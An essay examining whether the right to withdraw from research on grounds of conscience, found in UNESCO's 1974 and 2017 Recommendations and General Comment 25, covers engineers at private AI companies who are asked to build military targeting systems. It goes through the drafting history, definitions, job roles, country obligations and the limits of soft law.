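# Scientists' right to refuse harmful work, and whether it reaches private AI companies

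## Where the scientist's right to withdraw comes from

Since 1974 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, have recognised researchers' right to withdraw from projects that go against their conscience. The right was written mostly with public laboratories in mind, but private companies now do much of the most advanced research in artificial intelligence. It is unclear whether the right is of any use to the people who work at those companies.

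Suppose a manager at a private AI company tells an engineer to adapt one of the company's models to identify military targets. The work is lawful in the country where the company is based. The engineer thinks it is wrong and refuses, but wants to keep the job.

### Four ways to object

Refusing, in this sense, means declining assigned work on moral grounds while hoping to stay employed. Reporting, or whistleblowing, means telling a manager, a public authority or the press about harm or wrongdoing, and a person can report a project while continuing to work on it. Resigning ends the job and the employer's power to give orders, though duties of confidentiality usually continue. In a collective protest, staff act together by petition, walkout or strike, as Google employees did in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

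The right to withdraw does not fit neatly into any of these. It is a right to leave a project, and on a natural reading the researcher keeps the job, which makes it closest to refusing. But the clauses that grant it do not promise other work, or pay in the meantime, so an employer could accept the withdrawal and still have nothing for the person to do.

Some scientists object to working with a particular partner rather than to the work itself. The International Science Council (ISC), a worldwide body of scientific unions and academies, accepts that individuals may refuse to collaborate for reasons of conscience. In *The Right to Participate in and Benefit from Science* (2024), it adds that such objections must not amount to discrimination. This limit does not affect the engineer, who objects to a use of the model, whoever the colleagues or customers are.

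### The atomic scientists and the Covenant

The best-known case of a scientist withdrawing from a project came before any text recognised a right to do so. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up the attempt, and he left Los Alamos. As far as historians know, he was the only scientist to quit on grounds of conscience before the bomb was ready. In an account published in 1985, he wrote that security officers had a file of false spying allegations against him, and that he agreed to tell colleagues he was leaving for personal reasons instead of giving the real one.

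Other scientists objected but stayed on the project. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under the physicist James Franck advised the government against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. The following month the physicist Leo Szilard collected about seventy signatures on a petition to President Truman, but neither effort stopped the bombing.

Rotblat could return to a university post in Liverpool, but few people who object to their work have that option. In a draft of its *Report on Science Ethics* (2009), COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, warned against treating ethical conduct as "heroism" that only the virtuous can manage. The commission wanted ordinary institutions to make ethical conduct routine, and a written right to withdraw is one attempt to do that.

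The bombs of 1945 were also part of the background when states first negotiated a human right to science. *The origin and contested meaning of freedom in the human right* (Kinzelbach, 2024) traces the negotiations from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966 (the Covenant). Although delegates knew that science could do great harm, a majority rejected proposals, first from the Soviet Union and later from Czechoslovakia, to place science in the service of political goals such as peace. In the 1950s the delegation of the Republic of China (Taiwan) argued that scientists should take no instructions from outside and "should trust their consciences as their only guide".

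That argument was about interference by governments, and it did not put the word "conscience" into the article on science. In Article 15(3), states undertake to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". Kinzelbach found that the British delegation insisted on "indispensable" because the word would leave states room to limit science for reasons that included national security. Later interpreters read the article as protecting withdrawal from military work, although its final wording was partly meant to suit governments that had military secrets to keep.

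### What a treaty, a general comment and a recommendation require of a state

The Covenant is a treaty and binds the states that have ratified it. By Kinzelbach's count, 171 of the UN's 193 members have done so. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, signed it but has never ratified it.

The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a body of independent experts, monitors the Covenant. It examines the reports that states must submit and sometimes publishes a general comment, its reading of one part of the treaty. States do not vote on or ratify general comments, but they can expect the committee to use them when it examines their reports. *General comment No. 25* (2020), on science, lists what the committee thinks the treaty already requires of states: they must not interfere with the right to science, must stop others from doing so, for instance by ensuring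 that private investors do not restrict researchers' scientific freedom, and must provide effective remedies.

UNESCO's member states adopt its recommendations by vote at the General Conference. UNESCO's Constitution obliges each member to put a new recommendation before its competent authorities within a year, but what the member does after that is largely up to it. In the preamble to UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018), the printed edition of the text adopted on 13 November 2017, the General Conference recommends that states apply the provisions through "whatever legislative or other steps may be required", bring the text to the attention of research institutions and enterprises, and report back on what they have done.

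General comments and UNESCO recommendations are both soft law, meaning international texts that set standards for states but do not legally bind them. In practice, a state can do very little in response to a recommendation. When a member of the British parliament asked what the government had done about the 1974 text, the minister, Reg Prentice, replied that the government had informed its departments, which would inform the research bodies in their charge (Hansard, 1975).

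### The wording of 1974, 2017 and 2020

The right to withdraw first appeared in UNESCO's Recommendation on the Status of Scientific Researchers, which the General Conference adopted in November 1974. Scientists' organisations had pressed for such a text. The World Federation of Scientific Workers (WFSW), an international federation of scientists' unions and associations, had issued its *Declaration on the rights of scientific workers* in 1969, and the WFSW says the 1974 text largely follows those proposals. Governments' part in the drafting is harder to trace. Britain sent UNESCO comments on the plan, but according to Hansard, a minister told the House of Commons that they were too detailed to publish or summarise.

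The General Conference replaced the 1974 text with the 2017 Recommendation, and the Covenant committee added its own version three years later.

| Text | When a researcher may leave a project | Speaking out |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 Recommendation, paragraph 14 | "In the last resort", if conscience so dictates | May speak freely on the human, social or ecological value of projects |
| 2017 Recommendation, paragraph 16(a)(iii) | If conscience so dictates, where science or technology undermines "human welfare, dignity and human rights" or is "dual use" | May speak freely on the value of projects; in the cases that justify leaving, has a "right and responsibility" to report concerns |
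| General Comment 25, paragraph 13 | If conscience so dictates | May "freely and openly question" the ethical value of projects |

Under the 1974 condition, a researcher should argue first and leave only when argument has failed, whatever the project is about. For the engineer this would mean raising the objection with managers, perhaps proposing limits on how the model is used, and withdrawing only once they had turned the proposals down. Donders and Tararas (2021) point out in *Mainstreaming Science and Human Rights in UNESCO* that states could also depart from the text, provided they specified the cases "as explicitly and narrowly as possible". Defence research was an obvious candidate for such an exception.

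By 2009 COMEST considered parts of the 1974 text dated. The text formally covered all researchers, but its drafters had assumed that science was mainly a public-sector activity and that the main danger was the Cold War arms race. In 2013 the General Conference decided to open a consultation on a revision. WFSW's *For a revision of the 1974 Recommendation of UNESCO* (2014) was one of the calls for change, and it praised the old text for giving researchers a say in science policy.

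The new condition, "dual use", meets a demand that others made in the consultation. Dual-use research or technology can serve both civilian and military or otherwise harmful ends. The UK National Commission for UNESCO observed in its *UK submission to the UNESCO review of the Recommendation* (online 2024), written before the 2017 vote, that states had adopted the 1974 text just before dual use became a general worry, first in biology and later in fields such as robotics and data analysis. The commission also asked for a clear statement that scientists' freedoms and responsibilities apply in private companies, and for protection of whistleblowers from reprisal. The 2017 text addresses both requests. It covers researchers whatever the legal status of their employer, which the next section's argument depends on, and paragraph 16(b)(ii) says that those who employ or fund researchers should protect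 them from retribution.

None of this explains why "in the last resort" disappeared. The British submission contains no proposal about the phrase. In *A good news from UNESCO*, Lainé (2017), writing as president of the WFSW, said that after two years of contributions, UNESCO's staff produced a synthesis and sent it to the states. He described the version that reached the General Conference as "almost this synthesis". If that is right, the staff's draft settled most of the wording before the final vote. The drafters plausibly replaced a limit on when a researcher could leave with a limit on the kinds of project that justify leaving.

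The exchange benefits people who work on AI. A general-purpose model that a company adapts for targeting is dual use by any ordinary definition, so the engineer need not prove that the targeting itself violates anyone's rights. Nearly every large model is also dual use, so the condition excludes very little AI work. It suits a pure weapons programme less well, because a warhead with no civilian use is not, strictly speaking, dual use. A scientist working on one would have to argue that the project undermines "human welfare, dignity and human rights", and a hostile reader could take the "and" to require all three. Paragraph 16(a)(iii) also does not specify who decides whether the condition is met. The researcher's sincere belief may be enough, or an ethics board may have to agree.

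The reporting clause is a larger change than it looks. COMEST had noted that the 1999 Declaration on Science, endorsed by the UNESCO General Conference, went further than the 1974 Recommendation by giving scientists a special responsibility to try to avert unethical applications. The 2017 text moves in the same direction. Where the condition is met, scientists have a right to leave, but both a right and a responsibility to report. An engineer who sees the harm in the targeting project can stay on it without neglecting any listed responsibility, but neglects one by keeping quiet. The clause does not specify who should receive the report, which matters in practice because telling a manager and telling a newspaper carry very different legal risks.

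The Recommendation also still allows exceptions, but different parties now set them. Under paragraph 16(b)(v), the persons or institutions that employ, fund, govern or guide researchers may specify, again explicitly and narrowly, where they think it necessary to depart from the list. Read literally, this would let an AI company comply with the Recommendation even if its contracts barred staff from withdrawing from a named defence programme. The company could hardly bar withdrawal from all its work, because exceptions must be narrow.

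Paragraph 13 of General Comment 25 omits the 1974 condition, the 2017 condition and the duty to report. Scientists can withdraw on grounds of conscience alone. Limits on the freedom of research fall under article 4 of the Covenant. They must have a basis in law, promote "the general welfare in a democratic society" and be compatible with the nature of the right, and the committee adds that they must be proportionate. The state therefore has to justify any restriction, whereas the 2017 wording requires researchers to show that their project falls within the condition.

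The condition is already missing from *Science and economic, social and cultural rights*, a draft dated 2 January 2020 by the committee members Rodrigo Uprimny and Mikel Mancisidor, although a footnote cites paragraph 16 of the 2017 Recommendation as a source. The committee took outside comments on this draft until 14 February, so they cannot explain the omission. More cuts of the same kind followed before the committee adopted the final version at a session that ended on 6 March. For example, the draft still had researchers helping to choose methods that were "humanely, scientifically, socially and ecologically responsible", and the final text leaves those words out.

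Neither version of the paragraph gives a reason for the change, but the treaty suggests one. The Global Campus of Human Rights, a university network, points out that article 15(3) is about the freedom of science and does not address the responsibilities of scientists. A committee listing what that freedom includes would have had little use for a clause about duties, and the 2017 condition was in the same sentence as the duty to report.

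The committee's wording weighs against the view that the 2017 condition still applies by implication. An employer's lawyer might argue that it does, because the committee was only shortening a long clause and meant to change nothing. But the committee introduced its list as what the freedom includes "at the least", which makes the list a minimum. The draft also cited the whole of paragraph 16, while the final footnote cites only sub-paragraph (a)(v), on the sharing of data, so the condition can't be brought in through the footnote.

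## The case that AI company staff already have this right

The 2017 UNESCO Recommendation and General Comment 25 give researchers the right to withdraw, so they cover an engineer at a private AI company only if that engineer counts as a researcher. Many engineers would not call themselves researchers. The argument that they still have the right rests on the definitions at the start of the Recommendation, which are broader than the word "scientist" suggests.

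### How the definitions reach a company engineer

Paragraph 1(c) divides research and development into two kinds. "Scientific research" is study, experiment and theory-testing that generates scientific knowledge. "Experimental development" is the "adaptation, testing and refinement which lead to the point of practical applicability". Paragraph 1(d)(i) defines scientific researchers as "those persons responsible for and engaged in research and development", which includes people who only do development. The engineer whose manager wants a model to identify military targets would be adapting, testing and refining it until it worked, which is very close to the definition of experimental development.

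Paragraph 2(a) rules out the usual reasons for treating company staff differently. Under it, the text applies regardless of the employer's legal status, the field, the motive for the work, the application it most immediately relates to, or the person's professional or employment status. Profit is a motive and targeting is an application, so neither excludes the engineer. Paragraph 2(b) adds technicians, support staff and students who support and contribute to research and development.

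Paragraph 2(a)(v) makes professional status irrelevant, which counts against a strict reading of the "and" in "responsible for and engaged in" that would limit the definition to project leaders. Even on that reading, the junior staff it excluded would be covered as support staff. However, the right to withdraw appears in a list of the rights of "scientific researchers" that does not mention technicians. The opening of paragraph 16 mostly resolves this problem, because it says states should secure the rights of researchers "and others concerned by this Recommendation", who plainly include support staff. But this is an inference, and a person who qualifies as a researcher has the stronger claim.

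UNESCO's leadership thought the text extended to companies. In a covering letter to the *Certified copy of the Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers*, Azoulay (2018), then Director-General, asked ministers to pass the text on "because this Recommendation also concerns the private sector", as well as universities and funders. The letter was written after the vote, so it is evidence of how UNESCO's staff understood the text, not of what the states had agreed. Donders and Tararas list the private sector's growing role among the developments that the revision took into account. They also quote the Director-General's report of May 2017, written before the vote, which called researchers' professionalism and their freedom of expression and conscience the "backbone" of the new approach.

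In a 2020 blog post, *The UNESCO Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers will transform working conditions*, Eric Jensen wrote that the standards apply to researchers "whether in public, private or higher education". Jensen was then helping to design indicators for monitoring the Recommendation. Jensen also described 195 countries as signing "an accord", but countries do not sign recommendations. The post is better evidence of how supporters understand the Recommendation's scope than of how much force it has.

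### What employers should do

Paragraph 16(b) lists responsibilities for those who "employ, fund, govern, or guide researchers and/or research", which includes more than formal employers. An AI company that pays an outside firm for research funds the work and probably guides it, so the company has responsibilities towards people who are not on its payroll.

Under the Recommendation, employers and funders should make it possible for researchers to use their rights, including by setting up mechanisms such as ethics review boards, and should protect them from retribution. An AI company that followed this would give the engineer somewhere to raise the objection and would not dismiss, demote or pass over anyone for raising it. The Recommendation does not define retribution, but sacking someone for leaving a project is hard to describe as anything else. Together with the right to withdraw, this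 protection comes close to a right to refuse the work and keep the job. But the Recommendation does not promise the engineer other work, so a small company with a single contract could say it was making the engineer redundant, not punishing anyone, and the Recommendation does not address that case.

A company may believe, for instance, that supplying a democratic state's armed forces is a moral duty. Paragraph 16(b)(i) gives employers rights equivalent to those of researchers, provided that these do not impede researchers in exercising theirs. The company can therefore continue its defence work, but on this reading its beliefs do not entitle it to keep the engineer on the project.

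Paragraph 16(b)(v) lets employers specify narrow exceptions to their own responsibilities, so a company could in principle exempt a named programme even from the protection against retribution. But the company has to specify the exception, and if it has written nothing down, it has no exception to rely on. The paragraph does not set out when or where the employer should do this. Paragraph 38 is more exact about limits on publishing, which should be minimal, written into the terms of employment, and open to appeal. If companies did the same for withdrawal, an engineer would know before taking the job which projects nobody could leave.

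Paragraph 43 lists the provisions on working conditions that states should urge all employers to adopt. The list omits paragraph 16, but under paragraph 17 states should also urge "all other employers" to follow paragraph 16. The next section discusses whether companies must comply.

### Five jobs at an AI company

The 2017 Recommendation has no test for borderline work, but the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which countries use to measure research and development, does. It requires an activity to be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. The Recommendation does not adopt the manual, but the questionnaire on the Recommendation that UNESCO asked states to return by March 2025 sorts staff in the same way, into researchers, technicians and support staff. The questionnaire's definition of a researcher includes people who improve or develop models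 and software. Because the manual is meant for counting money and people, it can guide a reading of the Recommendation but cannot settle it.

**A pretraining researcher** works on the long first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of data. The researcher tries designs and data mixtures without knowing which will work, and keeps records so that colleagues can repeat the result. This meets all five criteria, and nobody on this list has a better claim to the title. Showing what is wrong with the project is harder, because a model has no particular use during pretraining. A researcher who worries about later military customers therefore has to rely on the phrase "dual use".

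**An infrastructure engineer** keeps the computing clusters running and writes the software that spreads a training run across thousands of chips. Much of this work is routine and would fail the test of novelty on its own. But under the OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft annex to the manual, routine software work counts if the wider project is research and development and could not go ahead without it. The draft's example is ordinary code that makes laboratory equipment record the data an experiment needs. A training run cannot go ahead without its cluster, so the engineer's work counts too, at least as support.

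Under the draft, work that does not serve only the research project also counts only in part. An engineer whose cluster both trains new models and answers customers' queries would have the right for part of the job. Software is in any case a large part of research and development. By the OECD's analysis, nearly 43 per cent of the research and development that American businesses carried out in 2021 went into software products or software embedded in other products.

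**A safety tester** tries to make a model behave dangerously before the public gets access to it. The definition of experimental development explicitly includes testing, and inventing new ways to break a model is research by most standards. Running a fixed set of checks before each release is closer to quality control, though it is still part of getting a product ready for use. Checks on a model already on sale are harder to fit under the definition, unless the results are used to develop the next version.

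A tester who withdraws removes one of the people best placed to notice the harm, so the right to report in paragraph 16(a)(iii) is probably more useful to testers than the right to withdraw. Reporting also has support elsewhere, because under paragraph 32, states should ensure that managements note and act on new hazards that researchers point out. That paragraph deals with health and safety, but it covers "all other persons likely to be affected" by the work.

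**A contract data labeller** marks up images or rates a model's answers so that developers can train on the results, often for an outsourcing firm or as a freelancer. Employment status does not matter under paragraph 2(a)(v). The manual has a category for external personnel, and the OECD includes supporting staff if they contribute directly to a project. Labellers do, because their labels go straight into training. As support staff, a labeller has the right only as one of the "others concerned". In practice, the main obstacle is that labellers may not know what their work is for. Someone who has spent a month drawing boxes around vehicles in aerial photographs cannot withdraw from a targeting project if nobody has told them that it is one, and the Recommendation does not expressly require anyone to tell them.

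**A sales engineer** demonstrates the product to customers and sets it up for them. Selling is not research and development, and the OECD's draft warns against confusing software development with experimental development, which has to resolve real uncertainty and produce new knowledge. Connecting a finished model to a customer's database does neither. But if a sales engineer spends three months with a defence ministry finding out whether the model can be made to work on radar images, that is the adaptation paragraph 1(c) describes, and the text would cover those three months but little else in the job.

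Whether someone has this right depends more on their task than on their job title. An engineer assigned to work on targeting has it even if the company calls the job "customer solutions".

### What a state could exclude

Under paragraph 1(d)(ii), each state may set criteria for who counts as a researcher, such as degrees, titles or functions, and "the exceptions to be allowed". A government could use this to limit the category to people with doctorates or to exclude defence contractors.

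The best reply is that states must set their criteria "on the basis of the provisions of this Recommendation". Excluding every company employee would contradict paragraph 2(a)(i), and excluding everyone who does military work would contradict paragraph 2(a)(iv). If a state has set no criteria, the broad definition applies. Someone who doesn't count as a researcher because they lack a degree may still qualify as support staff, because paragraph 2(b) does not provide for national criteria. This reply does not rule out a narrow exception, such as one for staff with security clearance on a named programme. A state could defend that exception quite easily, and it would exclude many of the people most likely to object.

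Paragraph 3 covers people who do research and development part-time, but only "at such times and in such contexts" as they are doing that work. An infrastructure engineer or a sales engineer with mixed duties would usually still be covered when refusing an assignment, since the refused assignment is itself research and development. The employer may punish the person later, perhaps with a poor review of their ordinary work. The sensible reading is that protection depends on the reason for the punishment, because otherwise an employer could avoid paragraph 16(b)(ii) just by waiting.

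### Secret work and the definition of science

Paragraph 1(a)(i) defines science as an organised attempt to understand phenomena through objective study and its "validation through sharing of findings and data and through peer review". AI companies publish some research but keep much of their training data and many of their methods secret. On this objection, their work isn't science, and the people who do it aren't scientific researchers.

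The most direct answer is that, in paragraph 1(c), "scientific research" refers back to the definition of science but "experimental development" does not. A person engaged in development is therefore a scientific researcher under paragraph 1(d)(i), whether or not an outsider ever reviews the results. Even if development must build on science in the defined sense, as a company's lawyer might argue, AI products do build on a large published literature.

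The rest of the document supports the same conclusion. Paragraph 38 regulates the restrictions that employers place on publishing, and it would have little purpose if the document did not cover restricted work. Accepting the objection would also exclude classified weapons research, the kind of work that did most to produce the idea of a right to withdraw, and would let any employer cancel the right by marking a project confidential.

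The objection is harder to answer under General Comment 25. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights borrows UNESCO's definition of science but has no separate category of experimental development, and it places the right to withdraw within the freedom of "scientific research". Even so, the committee says that knowledge counts as science if it rests on critical inquiry and can be tested and proved false. Company researchers test their claims by running experiments and replicating one another's work, even if not in public. The committee also counts information and communications technology as applied science and holds that doing science is not reserved for professionals. Those passages help a company engineer's case, although the committee wrote them mainly with the public's access to science in mind.

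### Whether the text is really for universities

Another objection is based on what has happened since 2017. In the part of UNESCO's questionnaire on researchers' freedoms and paragraph 16, nearly all the examples of good policy are academic: university ombudspersons, academic freedom committees and whistleblower policies "within academic settings". In a paper for its Executive Board, UNESCO (2024) set out a Call to Action on the freedom and safety of scientists, addressed to states, scientific communities, organisations and "other stakeholders", with no mention of companies. It is mostly about harassment, threats and political pressure, and does not mention leaving a project on grounds of conscience.

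States have taken a similar line. When the General Conference, meeting in Samarkand in late 2025, considered a report on the Recommendation's implementation, Sweden urged universities, as employers, to support researchers who face harassment. The text of the speech, published by Public & Science (2025), the Swedish organisation whose head gave it, does not mention companies. UNESCO convened a policy dialogue in Paris for June 2026 to present a new tool for governments to assess their own policies on scientific freedom.

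This record is fair evidence of UNESCO's priorities but weaker evidence of scope, since a body can put one group first without excluding another. In the same questionnaire, UNESCO lists for-profit enterprises among the sectors where researchers work and encourages states to consult private partners. The follow-up work also focuses on threats that come largely from governments and the public, which differ from a dispute between an engineer and an employer. Still, an engineer who cited paragraph 16 to a manager could find very little in that work that applies it to a company.

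### When every model is "dual use"

The 2017 text puts "dual use" in quotation marks but does not define it. Nearly every large model is dual use in the ordinary sense, so anyone at a company that builds general-purpose models could withdraw from any work, and only their own conscience would limit the right.

Legal definitions of "dual-use" vary in breadth. The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports covers items, including software, that can serve both civil and military purposes. Almost any capable model fits that definition, although the controls apply mainly to a list of specified goods. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, was narrower. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and that posed a serious risk to matters such as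 security or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. A small model built to spot vehicles from the air might have fallen outside that definition despite its obvious military use.

An employer would argue that the drafters must have meant the condition to exclude something. Defenders of the broad reading can answer that it does exclude much work in other fields, including most astronomy. They can add that the UN committee dropped the condition three years later, so a right limited only by conscience is not absurd.

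A middle reading fits the sentence better. Paragraph 16(a)(iii) refers to "those instances" in which science or technology is dual use, which suggests judging the project at hand by its likely uses, not by everything the technology could conceivably do. The engineer with the targeting assignment easily meets that test. A pretraining researcher would need to point to something concrete, such as an existing defence contract or a plan to seek one, which would not be difficult at a company that already sells to armed forces.

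The meaning of "project" matters as much, and the Recommendation does not define it. An engineer can withdraw from a single contract and work on something else, but if the project is the company's only model, withdrawing is hardly different from resigning. Staff at a company with many products can therefore use the right more easily than staff at a company with one, even if their objections are the same.

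### Support from other international texts

The UN General Assembly's 1998 Declaration on Human Rights Defenders helps most where the 2017 text is weakest. Article 10 provides, in a single sentence, that nobody should take part in violating human rights and that nobody should suffer "punishment or adverse action of any kind" for refusing to. This protects everyone, so a data labeller or a sales engineer doesn't have to qualify as a researcher. But it applies only if the work would violate human rights, and a sincere belief that it would is probably not enough. An engineer who thinks a targeting system will kill civilians unlawfully could invoke article 10, whereas one who objects to lawful warfare would have to rely on the 2017 text.

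Under Article 11, everyone also has the right to the lawful exercise of their profession. People whose profession can affect the rights of others should respect those rights and comply with the relevant professional standards. This gives an engineer some grounds for treating a professional code as more than a private matter between members, but the article contains no right to leave a project.

The European Charter for Researchers, which the European Commission issued in 2005 and the Council of the EU revised in 2023, supports the argument about scope. The 2005 version covers researchers in the public and private sectors, whatever the legal status of their employer, in words close to those of UNESCO's paragraph 2(a). Under it, employers should provide a complaints procedure, perhaps with an impartial ombudsman. It gives researchers no right to withdraw on grounds of conscience, and it states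 that their freedom may be narrower in industry, for instance to protect intellectual property.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the General Conference adopted in 2021, does not give AI staff a right to refuse work or withdraw from it, though it might seem the natural place for one. Its definition of "AI actors" includes researchers, programmers, engineers and data scientists, as well as companies. It calls for the protection of whistleblowers, and it holds that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. An engineer could quote that principle when objecting to a targeting project.

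The 2017 Recommendation applies to researchers in every field of science and technology, and the 2021 text did not replace it, so AI staff could keep the right without the 2021 text repeating it. An opponent could argue that the omission was deliberate, since the same states had the 2017 wording in front of them, but that argument would carry more weight if the later text had replaced the earlier one.

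## The case that the texts do not bind companies

Even if the engineer with the targeting assignment counts as a researcher and cites paragraph 16 of the 2017 Recommendation, a manager can answer that the company never agreed to it. The manager would be right on that narrow legal point. States adopted the Recommendation, companies had no vote, and as soft law it does not legally bind even the states.

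### "Recommended" rights

The sceptic's first argument is that UNESCO's General Conference wrote "should" where a treaty would use "shall". Paragraph 16 lists the right to withdraw among researchers' "recommended responsibilities and rights", and the matching list for employers and funders is also labelled "recommended".

The standards reach private employers only through governments, which should "urge" them to comply under paragraphs 17 and 43. In paragraph 43 the General Conference first reminds governments that they employ researchers themselves, have a leading responsibility and should try to set an example. The drafters expected governments to apply the standards to their own staff and to persuade everyone else. A minister who wrote to every AI company urging it to follow the standards would arguably have done what paragraph 17 recommends, even if every company ignored the letter.

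In the preamble, the General Conference takes "fully into account" the great diversity of national laws and customs that shape how countries organise research. A government that lets employers dismiss staff more or less freely could cite that passage to explain why it has changed nothing. The Recommendation also sets up no body to hear complaints and provides no penalties.

Paragraph 2(c) applies the text to institutions responsible for research and development, and paragraph 16(b) lists what employers of researchers should do. These passages describe how a company ought to behave, but a company that ignores them breaks no law unless some other rule makes them binding. A company could create such a rule itself by writing paragraph 16 into its employment contracts, and a court could then enforce it like any other contract term.

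### Where five countries stand

How far an engineer can rely on either text depends partly on whether their country belongs to UNESCO and has ratified the Covenant. A separate treaty, the Optional Protocol of 2008, lets individuals complain to the Covenant committee, but only about states that have also joined it.

| Country | UNESCO | Covenant | Complaints protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Member until 31 December 2026 | Signed 1977, never ratified | Not a party |
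| United Kingdom | Member | Ratified 1976 | Not a party |
| Germany | Member | Ratified 1973 | Joined 2023 |
| France | Member | Joined 1980 | Joined 2015 |
| China | Member | Ratified 2001 | Not a party |

The Trump administration announced in July 2025 that the United States would leave UNESCO. Under UNESCO's Constitution, a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the notice. This will be the third American departure, after those of 1984 and 2018. The country also had no vote on the 2017 text, because it had lost its voting rights in 2013 for not paying its dues.

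The United States should avoid defeating the Covenant's purpose because President Carter signed it in 1977, although the Senate has never approved it. This is much weaker than a duty to protect an engineer in San Francisco. From January 2027, the United States will be neither a party to the Covenant nor a member of UNESCO.

Where the engineer works can matter more than where the company has its headquarters, because a state's duties under the Covenant cover foreign companies' offices on its territory. An engineer in London who works for a Californian company is in a country that has ratified the Covenant. A colleague in Paris or Munich can also complain to the committee if the national courts don't help. An engineer in Beijing is in the same position as the one in London, at least on paper.

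### What governments have reported

Soft law can still have some effect if governments must explain in public what they have done about it. According to UNESCO (2019), its staff collect reports from member states every four years and combine them for a committee of the Executive Board, and the result then goes to the General Conference. The 2016–17 round still covered the 1974 text. Governments first reported on the 2017 Recommendation in 2021, and the General Conference considered the latest report in Samarkand in 2025.

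Sweden's speech there, which Public & Science published, gives an idea of what governments emphasised. Many stressed open science, citizen involvement and access to research data, areas in which a science ministry usually has a programme to describe.

The reporting system would be unlikely to reveal much about conscience or companies. When the General Conference adopted the Recommendation, it summarised the text in ten "key areas". Its summary of researchers' freedoms covers autonomy, academic freedom and public accountability, but not withdrawal. UNESCO built its latest questionnaire around the same ten areas, and its guidance notes on researchers' freedoms don't mention withdrawal either. The notes on employment come closest, with a contract that protects research staff against arbitrary dismissal as one example of a good policy. Governments also have to count the researchers in business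 enterprises, but that gives them no reason to describe what those enterprises allow their staff to refuse.

Participation in UNESCO's more recent work on scientific freedom has been modest. According to UNESCO, 36 member states, fewer than a fifth of the total, joined the online dialogue of October 2023 that led to its Call to Action on the safety of scientists. Eight governments, including Chile, the Netherlands and South Africa, then asked the Executive Board to take up the matter. None of the five countries in the table was among the eight.

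The monitoring also depends heavily on what governments say about themselves. In *Critical Voices* (2021), the Permanent Delegation of Denmark to UNESCO recommended formal hearings for professional organisations, and wanted UNESCO to collect "shadow reports" in which such groups give their own account of a country's record. The delegation also examined the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members comment on one another's human rights. Governments had accepted more than 60,000 recommendations through it, but hardly any concerned scientific researchers' freedom of expression. In *Review of management and administration*, a report for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, Goitsemang (2026) found that the lack of a central system for tracking decisions weakens accountability at UNESCO more generally.

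Reporting under the Covenant has a similar gap. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights observed in General Comment 25 that science is one of the subjects states give the least attention in their reports. Some government may have urged an AI company to let its staff withdraw from projects, but neither system would reliably reveal it.

### What the Covenant requires states to do about companies

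The sceptic's case is weaker against the Covenant. The Covenant doesn't bind companies directly either, but the committee reads it as requiring the states that ratified it to control what private parties do. Under paragraph 43 of General Comment 25, states must prevent "any person or entity" from interfering with the right to participate in scientific progress, and the committee names laboratories among these entities. Paragraph 20 makes freedom of research part of that right, and paragraph 13 includes withdrawal on grounds of conscience in that freedom. Together, these paragraphs mean that a state should stop a private laboratory from punishing a researcher who withdraws on those grounds.

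The committee never states that conclusion, and a sceptic can reasonably ask why. The only example in paragraph 43 that involves private money is about "private investment in scientific institutions", which fits a donor pressuring a university institute better than a company instructing its own employees.

The committee also had an obvious place to mention company staff in paragraphs 58 and 59, which are about research by businesses, but it does not discuss employees who object to a project. It accepts business research as compatible with the Covenant and often useful, though it warns that large-scale privatisation can do harm. Its specific worry is conflicts of interest, as when tobacco companies paid for research related to their own business, and it wants mechanisms for disclosing them.

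Paragraph 50, on publishing, is more helpful to the engineer. The committee wants states to ensure that any contractual limit on a scientist's right to publish is reasonable, proportionate and consistent with the public interest. It therefore accepts that states may have to regulate private contracts to protect the freedom of research. Withdrawing from a project is part of the same freedom, so a clause that barred staff from leaving any project should have to pass the same test. A written exception for one urgent programme might well pass it.

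Under paragraph 52, states must give priority to removing research limits that the Covenant does not permit, and to passing a framework law with remedies for violations. A state that has not done so must show that it made every reasonable effort. This is the most demanding language in the general comment that is relevant to the engineer's case, but the committee doesn't specify whether the limits include those that employers impose.

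Under paragraph 75, States should require private bodies, "especially" big technology companies, to carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for the harm their business may do, preventing it and accounting for the result. The committee's only specific example of what the law should require is that companies prevent discrimination in the input data and outputs of AI systems.

Some states have passed laws of this kind. Since 2017, France has required due diligence of companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, far more than Mistral, the country's best-known AI developer, employs. The European Union adopted a due diligence directive in 2024 and agreed in December 2025 to restrict it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a high turnover.

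Even a law that covered every AI company would help the engineer only indirectly. The company would have to examine whether its targeting system could contribute to unlawful killing, and the engineer's objection would be evidence it should consider. But the company could then decide to go ahead and still expect the engineer to do the work.

### How far the committee can go

All of this assumes that the committee has read the treaty correctly. The Global Campus of Human Rights calls General Comment 25 "authoritative guidance". Smith (2021), in *Scientific Purpose and Human Rights*, argues that paragraph 6, which says states should prioritise using science for peace and human rights over other uses, does not represent existing law. The paragraph resembles the Soviet proposal of 1948, which the Commission on Human Rights rejected by nine votes to four. Where the committee goes beyond the accepted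 boundaries of the law, Smith treats its comments as a supplementary aid to interpretation, to be weighed against the drafting history.

A company's lawyer could make the same argument about the right to withdraw, since the article on science does not contain the word "conscience". I think the comparison is weaker than it looks.

The delegates who voted against stating a purpose for science feared that governments would use it to control research. A right to leave a project gives governments no such control and takes no position on what science is for. Such a right is easier to derive from "the freedom indispensable for scientific research" than a ranking of science's proper uses.

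Smith expects states to settle such questions over time, partly through their reports under the Covenant. Those reports contain so little about science that this could take decades.

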